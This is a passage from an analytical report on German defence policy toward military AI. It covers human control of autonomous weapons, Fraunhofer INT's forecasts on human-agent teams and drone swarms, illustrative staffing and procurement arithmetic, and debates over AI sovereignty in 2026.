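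The group did not fully resolve the conflict between speed and control. It discouraged autonomous systems that target people directly, but later in the paper called such attacks "at least ethically questionable" and asked for scrutiny in every case. It also accepted that machines sometimes have to react automatically, and that nobody can fight off a large drone swarm by picking each target individually. No operator in such a fight could have the understanding and judgment of the entire situation that the group's definition requires.

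The Bundestag staff list five criteria for effective control:

- information about the system and an understanding of it
- predictability
- monitoring, with the possibility of intervening
- effective means of intervention
- clear attribution of responsibility

Huppertz's ideas of transparency and shared awareness fit the first three fairly well, but he said much less about the other two. An operator may fully understand what a drone is about to do and still be unable to stop it in time.

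### Germany's position in 2026

The German defence ministry (BMVg) now says openly in its AI policy that a weapon can be under human control without a person taking part in each attack. People should still take part in selecting and attacking targets whenever possible. Less human involvement may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

Germany and France have jointly set out conditions for control. Among other things, people must have suitable training, understand how the weapon works, monitor its reliability, and define the mission's goal, types of target, duration and area. They must also bear responsibility for the decision to use it. The operator of a swarm could meet all these conditions without seeing any target before the drones attack. The German government's standard is therefore easier to meet than the one Fraunhofer VVS set in 2020.

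Fraunhofer VVS wanted the models fixed before the official tests, but the ministry wants to retrain and update AI systems during missions, after validating them again. A fixed model could soon become useless if the enemy keeps changing its decoys and jamming. But each update can introduce new errors, and soldiers waiting for a better model will want the checks finished quickly.

In public, the Bundeswehr (2026) summarises its ethical standards more simply, saying that people should continue to make the important decisions and that AI supports them. For *Autonome Waffen*, an article for the investigative outlet CORRECTIV, Eckert (2026) asked the ministry what this means in practice. Its spokeswoman replied that people still decide whether to use military force, but gave two examples in which weapons could then act by themselves. In one, a person activates a ship's defences, which then engage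 incoming missiles, drones or attack boats. In the other, a weapon lays down suppressive fire on enemy positions to help rescue isolated soldiers.

An interviewee in Ethik und Militär's *If you do without superior technologies you forgo the ability to act* explained that such ship defences run fully automatically because the crew sees the threat so late. The commander decides when to switch them on, and would not do so when arriving in Kiel during its sailing festival. Suppressive fire is harder to justify in this way because there are people in the positions under fire. Some may be wounded or trying to surrender, and whoever activated the weapon may not know this.

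Eckert sees a shift from 2020, when the government told parliament that a person must decide on, control and answer for the use of a weapon. The shift is smaller than it first appears, because the government was referring to the use "as such", with its limits and conditions. That could already mean a single decision to activate a weapon within set limits. The ministry now says so explicitly and applies it to fire on enemy positions. It would not tell Eckert which steps of an attack a person must always carry out.

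The ministry also defines lethal autonomous weapons narrowly. Under its definition, such a weapon must be meant primarily to use lethal force against people alone. It must also perceive, decide and act without any human influence or control, and learn from the results. According to the Bundestag staff, most experts use the term for weapons that, once activated, find and attack targets without a person directing or confirming each attack. A drone that finds and attacks both tanks and soldiers inside an area set by an officer would generally fall under this broader definition, but not under the ministry's. Germany could therefore support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and still buy drones that many others would want the ban to cover.

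International law has not settled how much control people must keep over autonomous weapons. The approach under discussion at the United Nations would ban those that are unpredictable or target people directly, and limit where, when and against which targets armies may use the rest. On 6 November 2026, the Bundestag staff thought a binding agreement unlikely because the United States and Russia opposed it. On 17 November, Marxsen (2026) wrote in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* that states had failed to agree either to ban fully autonomous weapons or to regulate AI in weapons through a convention, and urged Germany to keep working for international rules. Until such rules exist, the Bundeswehr must obey the general law of armed conflict, but the German government largely decides for itself how much a person has to do before a weapon fires.

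## What do the assessments mean for the Bundeswehr?

INT's researchers expect AI to help people do demanding work with fewer staff. Guido Huppertz argued this in his 2022 column for Fraunhofer INT on human-agent teaming. He mentioned military uses of such teaming in command posts and in leading unmanned systems, and gave monitoring power stations, organising logistics and analysing satellite images as general examples.

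### Fewer people, more data

Huppertz argued that such teams will matter because demographic change will leave Germany short of skilled workers, digital data are growing in volume and importance, and people often have to react quickly.

An invented example shows how the first two reasons combine. Twenty analysts can each study 50 satellite images a day, or 1,000 in total, but 4,000 arrive, ten of which show something important. If the analysts choose images at random, they find an average of 2.5 of the important ones. If an agent first searches all 4,000 and forwards 400, including nine of the important ones, the analysts have time to study all 400 and find nine instead of 2.5.

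Eight analysts can check those 400 images. The other twelve could check 600 of the images the agent rejected. They would have a one-in-six chance of finding the tenth and might notice if the agent started missing more. An army short of staff will be tempted to give those twelve other work instead.

With unmanned systems, the savings depend on who else is needed. Suppose a unit flies 100 drones and needs 30 technicians to maintain them:

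| Drones per operator | Operators | Technicians | Total staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 5 | 30 | 35 |

A unit with 100 drones needs 90 fewer operators if each controls ten drones instead of one, but raising that to twenty reduces the number by only five more. At that point, the unit would gain more from drones that need less maintenance than from better agents.

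The gain in speed is also limited. According to the Bundeswehr, computers now process information from satellites and drones almost in real time. If 45 minutes used to pass between a photograph and a commander's decision, and analysts needed 30 of them, an agent that does the analysis in one minute cuts the total to 16. People may spend most of the remaining time discussing the situation and deciding, and cutting that time would weaken human control.

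### What research has to solve first

Huppertz listed many open questions. Agents need suitable software architectures and interfaces to exchange data with one another. Researchers also need objective results on how people and agents best work together, how to allow for differences between users, and how such a team can learn and train. Agents must account for stress, exhaustion and whether teammates like each other.

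Huppertz did not apply these questions to the Bundeswehr, but some are harder to answer for an army. An experiment with rested students may reveal little about a staff officer who has been awake for 20 hours. Soldiers also change posts regularly, so an agent that has adapted to one commander may work badly for the next. Huppertz gave no date for solving these problems and no estimate of how many posts the Bundeswehr could do without.

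### Buying drones and updating models

INT's public columns on swarms and automated machine learning contain no advice on procurement, but both forecasts have consequences for it. If swarms consist of simple, expendable robots, as Huppertz expected in 2016, the Bundeswehr would have to buy them more like ammunition than like aircraft.

If the Bundeswehr lost 5,000 drones a month in a war, and factories delivered 1,000 in the first month, 2,000 in the second and so on, deliveries would match losses in the fifth month. Over the first four months, the Bundeswehr would fall short by 4,000, 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 drones, so it would need 10,000 in stock when the war began. A much larger stock could be a waste if new jamming methods soon made the drones useless. In that case, paying manufacturers to keep spare capacity might be better than storing more drones.

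Building AI models faster would matter most after a weapon has entered service. Suppose an enemy introduces a new decoy, and the Bundeswehr needs two weeks to collect images of it, six weeks to build a new recognition model and four weeks to test it. If the enemy changes its decoys every eight weeks, the model always comes too late. Software that cuts model building to two days would shorten the process to 44 days, so the model would be useful for 12 days before the decoys change again. Any large further gain would have to come from faster data collection or testing, and Dirk Thorleuchter found in 2023 that software did little to automate data collection.

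The Bundeswehr must also be able to install the new model without rebuilding the weapon. It wants all future arms orders to include open software architectures so that it can upgrade weapons with AI more quickly, according to ntv's *Bundeswehr will Waffensysteme mit KI aufrüsten können* (2026). By November, it had been introducing a modular, open architecture in arms projects for several months, the defence news site hartpunkt reported in *MOSA* (2026).

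That month the German AI company Helsing gave the procurement office BAAINBw the source code of a mission operating system for the Bundeswehr. The software is the core of a procurement project called Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus, according to hartpunkt's article of that name (2026). Having the code should make it easier for the Bundeswehr to change the software or hire another company to do so, provided it has the necessary rights and enough people who understand the code.

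### How INT's advice reaches planners

INT's advice mostly concerns research planning, so it comes long before anyone orders a weapon. If the ministry accepts a recommendation to study swarms, the direct result is likely to be a research project, and other people may decide years later whether to buy swarms.

INT also organises a conference on future research for the ministry, the *Zukunftslagekonferenz*. Its intended audience includes BAAINBw and the Bundeswehr Planning Office. The fourth conference took place in Aachen on 1 and 2 February 2023, with more than 80 participants from the ministry, the Bundeswehr and research institutes. INT designed the event and led its scientific side. According to Fraunhofer INT (2023), participants rated civilian and military technologies on a common scheme to form a shared picture of what might matter to the Bundeswehr.

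A common scheme makes it easier to compare a new battery with a robot swarm, but the result depends on the criteria, which INT's press release does not give. Neurosymbolic AI will do badly if the scheme favours technologies that will be ready soon, but it may rank near the top if the scheme favours large possible benefits. The press release's examples of topics include quantum technology, sensors and cybersecurity but not AI, although the list is not complete.

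A good rating did not guarantee money. Alexander Schott, the ministry's new research director at the time, said that funds for defence research were tight. He wanted the results to contribute more directly to new military capabilities.

In February 2024, the ministry set up a Research and Innovation Hub in its planning department to develop a strategy. According to Fraunhofer INT's 2024 annual report, the institute advised the hub on fairly basic questions, such as what innovation is, how it relates to research, and how they lead to new military capabilities. INT planned to continue this work through 2025, when it expected the Bundeswehr's new research and innovation strategy to take effect. This role could give INT influence over how the Bundeswehr handles new technologies in general, rather than over specific choices such as whether to use swarms or single drones.

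### Has INT changed a decision?

No public document appears to show that the ministry changed a decision because of an INT assessment. INT describes whom it advises and how, but not which of its recommendations they followed. Even a large influence would be hard to see from outside, because the full studies are not public and a project that INT warns against may never start.

Public evidence shows that planners have used INT's work on robots. In 2013 the Planning Office published *Weiterentwicklungen in der Robotik durch Künstliche Intelligenz und Nanotechnologie*, a paper on what advances in robotics could mean for armed forces. All three authors worked for the Planning Office, not INT. But four of their notes, including those on evolutionary robotics and on robots that cooperate without central control, cite a 2010 report on autonomous robots by Huppertz, Klaus Ruhlig and three colleagues.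 The paper also lists four short magazine articles by members of the same team.

The Planning Office expected robots to help with reconnaissance, command, combat and support, and urged planners to consider defences against each new type of robot while developing it. It ruled out letting a machine alone decide to use a weapon. But the paper did not represent the ministry's official position, and the robotic transport projects it mentioned were already under way. The paper shows that INT's findings reached planners, but not that they changed spending.

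### Agreement and disagreement in 2026

The defence ministry's AI policy of April 2026 took many years to develop, as Locker and Brink (2026) noted in *Souveränität heißt nicht Autarkie*, an interview with Lieutenant General Michael Vetter, who heads the ministry's department for innovation and cyber. The ministry treats the EU's legal definition of an AI system as binding. The definition covers machine-based systems with varying degrees of autonomy, so it includes both of Huppertz's military uses, a planning assistant in a command post and a group of drones.

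Two months before the policy made explainability a requirement, the Bundeswehr universities in Hamburg and Munich called for state rules on explaining and verifying AI decisions. *KI-Souveränität der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2026), which they wrote at the ministry's request, also recommended European software for symbolic AI, the rule-based half of the neurosymbolic systems that Ruhlig had hoped would be easier to check.

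FKIE contributed to the study six weeks after absorbing INT. However, FKIE's only named contributor was Wolfgang Koch, and the universities did not mention INT. Many others were also asking for explainable AI by then, so the agreement does not show that INT persuaded anyone.

Huppertz expected agents to relieve a shortage of skilled workers. The Bundeswehr universities, however, want the Bundeswehr to recruit AI specialists with better pay, flexible entry for people from other careers and positions in the reserve. They also want national standards for the skills of those who test and approve safety-critical systems. With agents, the Bundeswehr may therefore need far fewer operators and analysts but more experts, who are even harder to find. In the drone example, ten additional specialists would raise the total from 40 to 50, still far below 130, but the Bundeswehr cannot simply retrain 90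 former drone pilots to fill those ten posts.

The universities also ask how Germany can keep control of AI that it may have bought abroad. Huppertz left this question out and asked how an operator can keep control of an agent. The universities define sovereignty as the ability to develop, provide, regulate and use AI systems securely and on one's own terms, and to switch them off if necessary. An operator might fully understand a drone and still be unable to use it if a foreign supplier withheld an update.

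Their remedies include several sources of military robots, a national robotics industry, language models that Germany can train from scratch, and a self-sufficient production chain for chips in Germany or Europe. They acknowledge that this would tie up a lot of money and staff, that common standards could make systems perform worse, and that models and computing equipment could quickly become outdated. Domestic production could also make swarms less appealing if it meant they were no longer cheap. If the price of a drone doubled, the same budget would buy half as many.

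Vetter argues, at least in the interview's headline, that sovereignty does not mean autarky. The Bundeswehr nevertheless insists on its own operating system for drones. If it controlled the software and interfaces, it could buy drones from several countries and replace a supplier without retraining every operator.

Frank Werner, a researcher at the German Institute for Defence and Strategic Studies (GIDS) in Hamburg, was more concerned with how the Bundeswehr uses AI than with where it comes from. In *Kriegstüchtig(er) durch KI?*, Werner (2026) criticised the Bundeswehr for apparently treating AI mainly as an addition to traditional weapons and ways of fighting. He acknowledged some changes, including a new innovation centre in Erding and the navy's experiments with new technology. But he argued that new technology brings large military gains only when combined with suitable weapons, new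 operational concepts and changes in organisation. Huppertz of Fraunhofer INT had also looked beyond the technology. He wanted to organise work around people and agents together, but did not go beyond the level of the team.

Werner borrows the example of the mounted archer from the philosopher Manuel DeLanda. The archer's strength came from combining rider, horse and bow, but even that combination achieved little on a battlefield unless many archers coordinated their movements. The same applies to an operator with ten drones. If the Bundeswehr bought the agents but still assigned one operator to each drone, it would save no personnel. If its commanders still planned for single drones, they would gain little from having ten.
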